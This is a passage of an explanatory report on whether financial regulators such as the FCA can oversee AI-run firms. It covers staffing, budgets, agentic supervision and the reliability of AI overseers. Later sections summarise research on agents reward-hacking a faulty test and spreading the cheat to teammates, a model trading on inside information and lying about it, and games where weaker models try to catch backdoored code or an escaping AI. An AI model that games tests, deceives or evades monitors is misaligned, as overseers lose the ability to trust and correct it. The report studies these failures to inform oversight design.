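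Regulators can hire people who are already trained, but those people may come from other bodies that oversee AI. The EU's AI Office attracted a specialist from Google and another from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The second hire helped the AI Office but did not increase the total number of people overseeing AI. Senior posts were harder to fill, and the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser when it had more than 125 staff.

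Pay is another obstacle, since AI companies want the same specialists and can offer them shares in the business. If a regulator had to pay twice as much per person to compete, a budget 8.6 times as large would pay for only 4.3 times as many staff. The law may also limit hiring. A bill to write the American AI centre into law would cap the number of "critical technical experts" it can employ, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

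### Is the shortage a political choice?

One objection to the projection is that governments choose how much to spend on oversight. A legislature that wanted better oversight could increase the budget by more than 5 percent a year.

The SEC's finances support this view. Lohse and colleagues report that from 1982 onwards the SEC collected more in fees every year than it could spend, because Congress sets its budget separately. In 2001 it collected $2.06 billion but had a budget of $430 million. Over the full period to 2010, the number of injunctions did not help predict the SEC's later budgets, which suggests that Congress wasn't adjusting the money to the amount of misconduct.

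Recent staff cuts at the SEC were choices too. Its enforcement actions fell much more steeply in 2025 than its staffing did, and Covington notes that the new leadership brought no new cryptocurrency cases. Priorities probably explain more of the fall in enforcement than capacity does.

Shortage is also far from universal. In 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed 57 regulators in sectors such as energy, water and transport. Most said they had received enough money for all their duties over the previous five years, according to the OECD's *Financial resources*. Only 8 percent of energy regulators reported a shortfall, compared with 35 percent of transport regulators. But the regulators were judging their own funding, and they did so before AI agents could do much of the work of the firms that regulators oversee.

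Money may not be the main constraint for the first few years. Suppose a regulator's budget starts at 0.1 percent of its industry's revenue, and revenue stays flat while operations double every year. Keeping pace would cost 0.86 percent of revenue after five years, which most industries could afford. After ten years it would cost 7.4 percent, and governments would have to ask whether that much oversight was worth the cost.

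A government could make funding rise automatically with the number of decisions by charging a fee for each one. If every year decisions double and the work rises by 54 percent, the fee per decision can fall by 23 percent a year and still cover the cost. Half of the regulators in the OECD survey are already funded entirely by fees, and most fee-funded regulators charge according to firms' revenue or activity. Fees based on revenue would fall behind as decisions multiplied, but fees based on activity could keep up if the regulator can keep the income. At 38 percent of the fee-funded regulators, some of the income can go to other purposes, usually the central government's budget.

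Legislators would also need to know how much money to provide. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill on the American AI centre, called its proposed $20 million a year insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment and acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed, as Roll Call reports. Planning is harder still because 90 percent of the regulators in the OECD survey get their budgets one year at a time, which makes it risky to hire people who need two years of training.

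The objection is therefore right about much of today's shortage. A government that wanted a few hundred well-paid people to test the most advanced models could hire them, and Britain has come much closer to doing so than the United States. With enough political will, regulators could also keep up with operations that grow by 10 or 20 percent a year. But no government can increase its number of experienced examiners by 54 percent a year, and one that tried would get an agency full of trainees. If a regulator's staff grew by 12 percent a year, as Britain's did for three decades, each examiner would have to handle 37 percent more work every year to keep up with operations that double yearly.

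## Do overseers have to use AI themselves?

No financial regulator could read its industry's data by hand. The FCA takes in a billion rows of data a day, according to Rathi. At one second a row, reading them would take nearly 35,000 people working eight-hour days, about six times the FCA's staff. Overseers already rely on software for this kind of work, but how much of their other work they should give to AI is an open question. Some economists think supervisors will lose control of the financial system unless they have AI of their own, and a review for the FCA called such tools a necessity. The case for using AI is strong for finding patterns across many firms and reacting to very fast crises, but weaker for checking a single firm. Overseers have so far reported few measured gains from the AI they use.

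### The argument from competition and speed

Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann set out the argument in a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics. They start by arguing that a bank that uses AI can manage its risks, trade and serve customers better than its rivals, who must then adopt AI too or lose business. In their view, authorities can do little or nothing to slow this down.

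Supervisors work at human speed, relying on periodic reports and inspections. They have less money than banks and compete with them for the same experts. A bank's AI can search the rules for loopholes much faster than supervisors can close them. For instance, it could look for ways to restructure trades so that the bank needs less capital for the same risk.

The difference in speed matters most in a crisis. AI systems can monitor one another's trades and react within seconds. If one starts selling, others may treat that as confirmation of trouble and sell too. Many banks buy their systems from the same few vendors, so their systems are more likely to reach the same conclusion at once. A crisis that used to unfold over days or weeks could be over in minutes or hours, before any committee has met.

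Danielsson and Uthemann also think AI weakens the usual sanctions, because fines and lost bonuses influence bankers but not algorithms. After a disaster, investigators may be unable to tell whether the bank, the vendor, an executive or the model's developers were responsible. They conclude that authorities need their own AI, and that their supervision and financial stability divisions should run it, not the IT department.

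The premise about competition has some support. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 352 financial firms and found that 81 percent were adopting AI at some level and 52 percent were at least piloting AI agents. But the most common uses were mainly in the back office, and only 14 percent of firms saw AI as transformational for their strategy. Forty percent reported higher profits from AI, and 43 percent reported no change. Firms clearly feel pressure to adopt AI, but a bank that held back for a few years would probably survive.

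Authorities also have more influence over the pace of AI adoption than the essay suggests. A supervisor could require a bank to hold extra cash if AI manages its liquidity, which would make that use of AI less profitable.

The claims about crises come from economic reasoning, and the essay gives no example of a run that AI caused. It does cite an experiment in which a language model, told to obey securities law, traded on inside information and lied about it. This is good evidence that such models can be hard to control, but it has little to do with speed. Speed is also an argument for automation in general. A stock exchange can halt trading without AI whenever prices fall by a set percentage.

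### Linked systems, joint training and automatic lending

Danielsson and Uthemann propose a direct link between a supervisor's AI and each bank's AI. In 2024 the Bank of England ran a system-wide exercise in which financial firms could adjust their strategies as a simulated crisis developed. A direct link could make such exercises routine. The supervisor's system might query every bank's system for its planned response to a 10 percent fall in bond prices, add up the planned sales, estimate how much further prices would fall, and repeat the query with the lower prices. After a few rounds, the supervisor would know whether the selling would die out or keep growing. The results are useful only if the banks' systems would act the same way in a real crisis.

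A second proposal, federated learning, is meant for data that authorities are not allowed to share across borders. Each authority trains a copy of the same model on its own records and sends a coordinator only the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The coordinator combines the weights into one model and sends it back, and the cycle repeats. The authorities get a model trained on all their records without sharing the records themselves.

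Danielsson and Uthemann say it is practically impossible to recover individual records from the weights, partly because the networks have far more parameters than they need. They offer no evidence for this, and very large networks can memorise parts of their training data, so authorities would probably want extra safeguards. A jointly trained model can learn what money laundering typically looks like, but it can't connect one launderer's accounts in three countries, because each authority sees only its own records. Other projects are working on that problem, including Project Aurora, listed by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which combines AI with privacy technologies so that authorities can analyse laundering across borders together.

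Danielsson and Uthemann's most radical proposal is an emergency facility that lends to banks automatically. If each bank's AI predicts that the central bank will supply cash within seconds, the bank has less reason to sell before the others do. They even say that crises become more likely if private AI systems infer that the authorities aren't paying attention. But a bank that can count on instant support may keep less cash, and its AI could learn which actions trigger the lending. A central bank would have to design the trigger carefully, since nobody would have time to correct a mistake.

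Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that most authorities could afford to build the AI they need. They put the cost of a high-quality private system at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, which is more than the FCA spends on all its information technology in a year. Renting a commercial system from a foreign vendor would be much cheaper, but confidential data might leak. They suggest that authorities work with vendors in their own country, where they have more control.

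In the Cambridge survey, 65 percent of regulators and 63 percent of firms ran internal workflows on external foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. OpenAI's models were the most popular among regulators, at 48 percent. The cost of building a model from scratch is therefore less of an obstacle than the essay implies, but many authorities outside the United States now depend on an American supplier.

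### The FCA's agentic supervisory model

The most detailed official plan comes from a review that Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led at the request of the FCA's board. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) recommends an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents monitor firms continuously and prepare work for human supervisors. The review team received 140 written submissions and commissioned a survey of more than 5,000 consumers.

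Mills gives three reasons for the FCA to use AI. AI could speed up routine work such as processing applications. It could also help the FCA detect harm earlier and handle more cases. Finally, the FCA has to keep up with firms, consumers and criminals, who will all use AI to act faster.

The word "necessity" applies specifically to tools that detect risks across the whole financial system. Supervisors mostly examine one firm at a time, and some problems are invisible at that level. Mills's example is a widely used model that starts to behave differently after an update. Each firm notices a change too small to act on, but the combined harm may be large.

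For example, suppose 50 lenders use the same model, each makes 1,000 loans a month, and 2 percent of the loans lead to a complaint. An update to the model then raises the complaint rate to 2.5 percent.

| | One lender | All 50 lenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual complaints per month | 20 | 1,000 |
| Complaints after the update | 25 | 1,250 |
| Standard deviation from month to month | 4.4 | 31 |
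| Size of the increase in standard deviations | 1.1 | 8 |

A single lender would see an ordinary bad month, but an overseer who pooled complaint figures across lenders could be almost certain that something had changed, provided the complaints were independent.

But this calculation doesn't require AI. A spreadsheet can add up 50 numbers if the lenders all count complaints the same way. AI is useful when they don't, because it can read the complaints themselves and sort them into common categories. It can also look for patterns that nobody thought to count.

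Mills describes five roles that people can have as AI takes on more of the work. The table shows what AI would do for a supervisor in each.

| Human role | Division of work | Use in supervision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator or collaborator | The person uses AI as a tool, or the two plan and act together | Searching, summarising, drafting and checking information |
| Consultant | AI compares options and recommends one, and the person decides | Monitoring risk indicators, linking evidence across firms, proposing further questions |
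| Approver | AI prepares an action, and the person authorises it | Preparing information requests, findings and supervisory actions |
| Observer | AI acts continuously within agreed limits, and the person watches the results | Mills advises the FCA not to go this far |

The FCA would therefore stop at the approver stage, where AI may prepare an intervention but a supervisor has to authorise it. The work this sign-off requires depends on how long a proper check takes and how often the AI is wrong.

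Mills also wants the FCA to automate "routine, lower-risk processes", which would presumably loosen the limit by letting some actions go ahead without individual approval. People would remain responsible for dealing with firms, except when an FCA agent communicates with a firm's agent. If the FCA's agent asks a lender's agent for last week's refusals and then sends follow-up questions, it isn't clear whether a supervisor would have to approve each question.

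Mills proposes that the FCA adopt AI in phases, starting with tools for authorising firms, supervising them and taking enforcement action. The FCA would also prepare agents to sort firms' submissions, test the evidence in them against its expectations, and keep logs of unresolved issues. Other tools would monitor the whole market. The supervision, policy, intelligence and enforcement teams would have to work more closely together to act on what these tools find, and staff would need training. The recommendation sets no dates or budget.

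Firms would have to supply much of the data the system needs. At present they send periodic returns and answer one-off requests. Mills wants them to provide timely, structured data on customer outcomes, and to send more of it when relevant events happen. Large firms could probably do this sooner than small ones, which might need simpler systems or more time. Mills leaves open whether all the data must be machine-readable before FCA agents can communicate widely with firms' agents, and recommends studying that separately.

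More frequent data can also produce more false alarms. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, warns that near-continuous supervision could "generate noise at regulatory scale". Suppose the FCA runs one automated test on each of its 35,500 firms, and the test wrongly flags one sound firm in 1,000. Running it quarterly would produce about 140 false alarms a year, while running it every working day would produce almost 8,900 if the errors are independent. The FCA could reduce that number by waiting for several warnings in a row, but it would lose some of the speed of continuous data.

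### What the FCA has decided since

The model remains a recommendation. The FCA's page on the review, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), presents all seven of Mills's main recommendations as matters for the board to consider. When the report came out in July, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, said the recommendations built on work already under way, including the FCA's own use of AI (International Adviser, *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*).

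In October the FCA went further and said it planned to become an "agentic regulator", according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. It wants to automate more supervisory work, analyse firms' activities with AI and intervene sooner. This endorses the direction of Mills's recommendation but does not commit the FCA to any of the individual steps.

A few days later, Rathi's draft speech for a City of London dinner described agents that could review cases, pull together a firm's returns and other intelligence, and flag gaps for staff. People would still judge possible market manipulation by AI and risks to the wider financial system. The draft gave no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026).

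The FCA has a practical reason to hurry. EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026) reports that it expects to take over anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 businesses and sole practitioners from autumn 2028. That would almost triple the number of businesses it oversees, although its duties towards the new ones would be much narrower. It doesn't seem to lack applicants for AI work, since hundreds of people applied for two senior posts.

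### Tools in use and their measured gains

The FCA has the most data for market monitoring. Firms send it more than 8 billion transaction reports a year, according to A-Team Insight's *Inside the FCA's Data Factory*, or about 32 million per trading day. These reports are only a small part of the billion daily rows, and much of the rest is presumably orders and other market records. The FCA uses the transaction reports to detect and investigate market abuse, prevent financial crime and supervise firms.

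In June 2026 Rathi said the FCA was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in this work. In October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, described a "market first responder agent" among a set of tools for supervising the transaction reports of about 9,000 smaller wholesale firms. Rusu expects automation to give supervisors more time for complex work, EconoTimes reports. Neither official said how many more cases of abuse the FCA had found or how much sooner.

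| FCA tool | What goes in | What comes out | Reported gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation of simpler cases | Case files | Processed cases | From up to four hours to about six minutes per case |
| First responder for wholesale markets | Market data, including transaction reports | Possible abuse for supervisors to examine | No figure |
| Other tools for smaller wholesale firms | Transaction reports from about 9,000 firms | Routine supervisory work | An expected saving of time, with no figure |
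| Case-review agents | Firms' returns and other intelligence | Gaps and concerns for staff to follow up | None yet, as the idea is still under consideration |

Only the first row contains a measured result, and it measures speed. It doesn't show whether the decisions are as good as before, or how much the FCA's total capacity has grown. The total depends on how much staff time the simpler cases used to take. If they took a share s of all working time, and AI makes them f times as fast, capacity rises by a factor of

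1 ÷ (1 − s + s/f)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. For the FCA's simpler cases, f is at most 40. The table uses that figure to show the effect for different values of s, and how long each gain would last if the work per examiner grew by 37 percent a year, the rate projected earlier for operations that double yearly.

| Share of staff time that AI speeds up 40-fold | Capacity compared with before | Time until the gain is used up |
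| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 1.1 times | 4 months |
| 50 percent | 2.0 times | 2 years |
| 80 percent | 4.5 times | 5 years |
| 95 percent | 13.6 times | 8 years |

A fortyfold gain on a tenth of the work therefore adds only about 11 percent to capacity. Even infinitely fast AI would add about the same, because people would still spend as long as before on the other nine-tenths. To keep up for more than a few years, a regulator would have to use AI for most of its work, including much of the questioning and judging that Mills and Rathi want to leave largely to people. Supervisors could keep the final decision and still save time if AI prepared the evidence well enough for them to decide faster.

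Elsewhere, financial authorities mostly use AI for similar jobs. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 31 percent of the 130 authorities it surveyed were piloting or had deployed AI for market surveillance and detecting misconduct. The figure was 27 percent for supervising firms' defences against money laundering and terrorist financing, and 25 percent for consumer protection. These figures include pilots, so fewer authorities may have such tools in regular use.

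Results are scarce partly because they are hard to measure. Among the regulators, 63 percent said they found it difficult to measure the value of AI, as did 55 percent of the firms. A lender can compare its profits before and after adopting AI, but a market supervisor who finds more suspicious trades than last year may have a better tool or may be seeing more abuse. To find out which, the supervisor could run the old and new methods on the same data for several months, have investigators follow up a sample of the alerts from each, and count how many lead to real cases.

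### How far authorities lag behind firms

In the Cambridge survey, 40 percent of financial firms said they had reached one of the two advanced stages of AI adoption, "scaling" or "transforming", compared with 20 percent of authorities. Another 33 percent of authorities were running pilots, and 48 percent were still exploring AI or not using it. Only 2 percent of authorities had reached the transforming stage, according to FStech's *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds*.

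Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that firms are adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors. But the survey behind this figure compares how far each group has got, and doesn't show whether the gap is growing. The organisations also rated themselves, and "scaling" may mean something quite different at a small payments company than at a central bank.

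The reasons authorities gave for their slow progress suggest that money for AI models is only part of the problem. Forty-eight percent cited a lack of training, 47 percent a lack of talent, 46 percent a lack of data and 45 percent a lack of technology. In addition, 46 percent of authorities used no cloud computing, which would make it harder for them to run large models on sensitive data or to receive continuous data from thousands of firms.

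More worryingly, only 24 percent of authorities collected data on AI adoption in the industry, and 43 percent had no plans to start within two years, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. An authority that doesn't know which firms use which models can't tell how many of them would fail together. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to record which AI system each division of a bank uses, how the vendor trained it and where the bank obtained it. An ordinary questionnaire could gather most of that information.

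### Accountability without equal computing power

The Cambridge report, as quoted in the law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, advises overseers to adopt agentic AI "to match the systems they oversee". The opposing view is that supervisors don't need to match firms' computing power, because they can make firms prove that their own systems work.

*Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site by contributors writing in a personal capacity, comes close to this position. It argues that good oversight depends more on better supervision under existing rules than on new regulation. Its main example is the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, in which firms work with the regulator as they introduce AI systems in real markets.

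A firm that joins starts by explaining its system's design, data, controls and likely failures. The FCA and the firm then work out how to test the system and what evidence would show that customers get good outcomes. The firm runs the tests and remains responsible for the result, and the FCA doesn't approve the system. The FCA therefore needs people who can judge evidence, but it doesn't need a copy of the firm's computing equipment.

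Checking an operation can take far less computing than running it. By the rule of three, a sample of 3,000 decisions is enough to check a 0.1 percent limit on violations, and that is only 0.012 percent of a lender's 25 million decisions. Even if the overseer's AI used 100 times as much computing per decision as the lender's, the check would take only 1.2 percent of the computing the lender used.

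Clear responsibility also addresses part of Danielsson and Uthemann's argument about sanctions. Even if a fine has no effect on an algorithm, it matters to the managers who chose the algorithm and set its limits. In November 2026 the FCA published its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It reminded firms that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). If a manager is accountable for the agent regardless of what went wrong inside it, investigators don't always need to reconstruct why it made a particular decision.

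In the Cambridge survey, 38 percent of regulators put primary responsibility for AI on the financial firm, compared with 18 percent of firms and 16 percent of AI vendors. Firms and vendors most often wanted responsibility decided case by case, which would leave investigators much more to work out after each failure.

The FCA's testing programme has also encountered the limits of this approach, because an agent can carry out a task in more ways than a firm can test in advance. Firms often respond by adding human control, but the OECD contributors consider that a limited way to check everything an agent might do. An overseer who relies on the firm's evidence therefore has no evidence about behaviour the firm didn't test.

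Accountability also can't replace speed in a crisis. The threat of a penalty next year may make a bank more careful when it chooses an AI system, but it won't stop a run that is already under way. Evidence from individual firms also misses problems like the one in Mills's example, where each lender's month looks normal and only the total is alarming. For such problems, an overseer needs its own data on the whole market and tools that can analyse it quickly, though it still needs far less computing power than all the firms combined.

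Some gaps call for legal powers before better technology. About 26 percent of British consumers trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, according to Mills, yet a company that offers such a tool may not be carrying out a regulated activity. The FCA can recommend changes to the boundary between regulated and unregulated activities, but the Treasury sets it. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports the FCA's warning that personal AI agents can make that boundary less clear, and that some may come to need authorisation as they develop. Until such providers are within its remit, the FCA can't supervise them as it does lenders, and an advanced monitoring system would have little information from them to analyse.

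## Can AI overseers be relied on to check AI-run operations?

AI can reliably check other AI where a rule is exact enough for a computer to test, but it is much less reliable where a rule calls for judgement. In experiments, AI overseers often fail when overseeing stronger systems, make the same mistakes as the models they check, and favour answers that resemble their own. Requiring an official to approve each action can catch some of these errors, but it limits how much work AI can save, and people tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

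### Where checking is cheaper than doing

The hope behind AI oversight is that checking work takes less effort than doing it, as with a sudoku that takes an hour to solve and a minute to check. In November 2026, for example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. At one line a second, a person working eight-hour days would need more than two years to read it. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day.

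*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four checks on the proof. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of those programs have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof.

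Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files finished without errors on 21 November. None of this checking required anyone to understand the argument. On 22 November, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was still a 265-page draft that took 13 key claims as given.

Only the first of the four checks needs human judgement, because someone has to decide whether the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Some financial rules are almost as exact. A computer can check whether a lender charged the agreed interest or paid a refund within 30 days, provided the records are accurate.

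"Fair treatment of customers" is not a standard of this kind. Suppose a lender's AI agent persuades a borrower to combine three debts into one longer loan, which lowers the monthly payment but raises the total cost. Whether this was fair depends on what the borrower understood, what they needed and what alternatives they had, and experienced examiners might disagree. An overseer could instead test something measurable, such as whether the total cost rose by more than 10 percent, but as with an interest rate cap, a lender could pass and still do harm. Unlike a Lean proof, which contains everything needed to check it, a loan file may also leave out the conversation that misled the borrower.

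In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI checking helps on different tasks. They had 37 language models solve problems from nine sets and judge one another's answers. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. For example, if a model gets 600 of 1,000 answers right, and a checker approves 90 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones, then 82 percent of the 660 approved answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the checker instead approves 80 percent of the wrong answers, the gain falls to about 3 points.

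Gains from checking were consistently higher on mathematical and logical tasks. They were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. More accurate models were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family. This may be partly because newer models already check their work as they go, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of the answers from one recent model family.

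### When the overseer is the weaker system

A regulator will often have less capable AI than the firms it oversees. AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies this problem with four games in which one model tries to evade oversight and another tries to stop it.

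The researchers rated each model's general ability on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each game rose with general ability, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
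| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7 percent |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly working against the group | 13.5 percent |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0 percent |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4 percent |

A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so the Debate figure is less encouraging than it looks. The estimates already account for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 80 percent of the time succeed together only about half the time.

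In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent. In Backdoor Code it helped the opponent more, because stronger models were more likely to write a flawed program that worked, not because they were better at hiding the flaws. A regulator therefore has good reason to pay for a capable model instead of a cheap one, but how much this helps depends on the task.

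These success rates are probably too pessimistic for everyday supervision. The researchers instructed one side to deceive, while most faults in a lender's AI will be accidents. An examiner can also demand records, question managers and rerun decisions, none of which the games allowed. But the games were simple, and the models date from early 2025 or earlier. Engels and colleagues describe their work as a first small step.

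AI developers themselves don't appear to depend on such methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies a more basic gap: nobody has verified that the overseer AIs reliably pursue the goals people set for them.

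### Overseers that share the firm's mistakes

An overseer's AI can also fail because it is too similar to the firm's. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a larger model from the Llama family as 67 percent correct. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent, so the judge had overrated both and ranked the weaker model higher.

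All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. In their work on correlated errors, Kim and colleagues explain how this can happen. A judge approves a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrates stronger models, because it can't recognise a right answer to a question it would have got wrong.

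Suppose a lender's model makes 25 million decisions a year and gets 1 percent of them wrong, and the overseer's model reviews every decision. In this invented example, an overseer's model unrelated to the lender's repeats a tenth of the lender's errors, and one from the same vendor repeats 60 percent of them.

| | Unrelated model | Same vendor's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lender's wrong decisions | 250,000 | 250,000 |
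| Errors the overseer finds | 225,000 | 100,000 |
| Errors the overseer misses | 25,000 | 150,000 |
| Error rate the overseer sees | 0.9 percent | 0.4 percent |

An overseer that uses a model from the same vendor as the lender's misses six times as many errors as it would with a different vendor's model. It also concludes that the lender is more than twice as accurate as it is, so it may decide to check the lender less closely.

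AI models used as judges can favour answers from their own model family, even when they never judge their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of older open models, which anyone can download and run. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. The judges also changed their verdict 55 percent of the time when the same two answers were shown in the opposite order. An overseer that asks AI to compare two explanations from a firm should at least ask twice, reversing the order the second time.

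Hiding which model wrote each answer probably won't stop AI judges from favoring their own. In the medical tests in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced this bias.

Choosing a different vendor seems the obvious remedy, and the results from Lu and colleagues support it. But it may help less with the best current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

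effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, ten judges count as ten. If it is 1, they count as one. For ten judges built from small open models, ρ was about 0.21, so the panel carried as much independent information as 3.5 judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at about 92 percent on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth only 1.4 judges.

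Among the six leading models in the study, errors were about as similar between companies as among three Gemini models from Google. Errors were much less similar between a leading model and a small open one, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the added independence didn't always improve accuracy. On the same test, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different companies.

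Agreement among models also doesn't protect against a misunderstanding they all share. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry question that asked for energy per gram. All four models on the panel gave it per mole, the unit chemists usually use, and so agreed on a wrong answer. Four models reviewing loan files might similarly all read "income" as income before tax when the rule means income after tax.

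An overseer can measure how different two models are before it relies on one to check the other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the ordinary written answers of 38 models by how well they compress together, which reveals shared patterns. The fifth of model pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much excess overlap in their errors as the pairs that differed least. This is a correlation, and the study didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models improves oversight. Hossain and colleagues recommend the more direct method of running the models on a small set of trusted examples to see which mistakes they share. Regulators already have suitable examples in the files that their examiners have judged by hand.

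### Cheating that spreads among agents

AI agents that work together can also pick up bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

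OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. The most worrying result for oversight is that 34 percent of the agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, almost always one labeled as rejected by the reviewer. The rejected code still showed them a method that passed the test.

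Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that number to 12, and a second warning reduced it to two. In networks of 256 agents where nothing was labeled, 30 percent of agents were cheating three rounds after the first cheat appeared, compared with 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings.

The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also didn't always persist. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task involved programming, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often this would happen in a lender's operations.

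An examiner who tests one agent by itself can badly underestimate how a team of the same agents will behave. An overseer should test agents in groups, with the shared records they would have in operation. It should also test its own agents this way if they share a case log, because one agent's shortcut in reviewing files could spread to all of them.

### The limit that human sign-off sets

If AI overseers can make these mistakes, it makes sense to have an official approve what they propose, as the Mills Review recommends for the FCA. But by Amdahl's law, if a share h of the original work on each case still needs an official, the total speed-up cannot exceed

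1 ÷ h

If a fifth of the work needs an official, the regulator can handle at most five times as many cases. The share that needs an official, h, must be below 15 percent to achieve the 6.7-fold gain needed under the earlier five-year projection. An official would then have about 36 minutes for a case that used to take four hours. If the same growth continued for ten years, the regulator would need a gain of about 45 times, and the official would have a little over five minutes per case.

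The official must both check and correct the AI's work in those minutes. Suppose checking a draft takes a share c of the original time, and a share e of drafts are wrong, so the official redoes those cases from scratch. Then h = c + e.

| Time to check a draft, as a share of the original work | Drafts that are wrong | Largest possible speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 6.7 times |
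| 10 percent | 20 percent | 3.3 times |
| 2 percent | 5 percent | 14 times |
| 2 percent | 20 percent | 4.5 times |

An AI system that gets a fifth of its cases wrong can't speed up the work more than fivefold, however quickly officials check its drafts. Making it more accurate would then help far more than making it faster.

When AI searches for violations, false alarms also use up officials' time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. Suppose 0.1 percent of a lender's 25 million loans break the rules, and an AI checker flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It flags about 272,000 loans, of which only 8 percent break the rules. At an hour each, reviewing them would take about 180 examiners. That is far fewer than the almost 17,000 needed to read every loan by hand,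 but still a lot for one lender. If the checker wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the compliant loans, about 32 examiners would be enough, and almost half of the loans they reviewed would break the rules.

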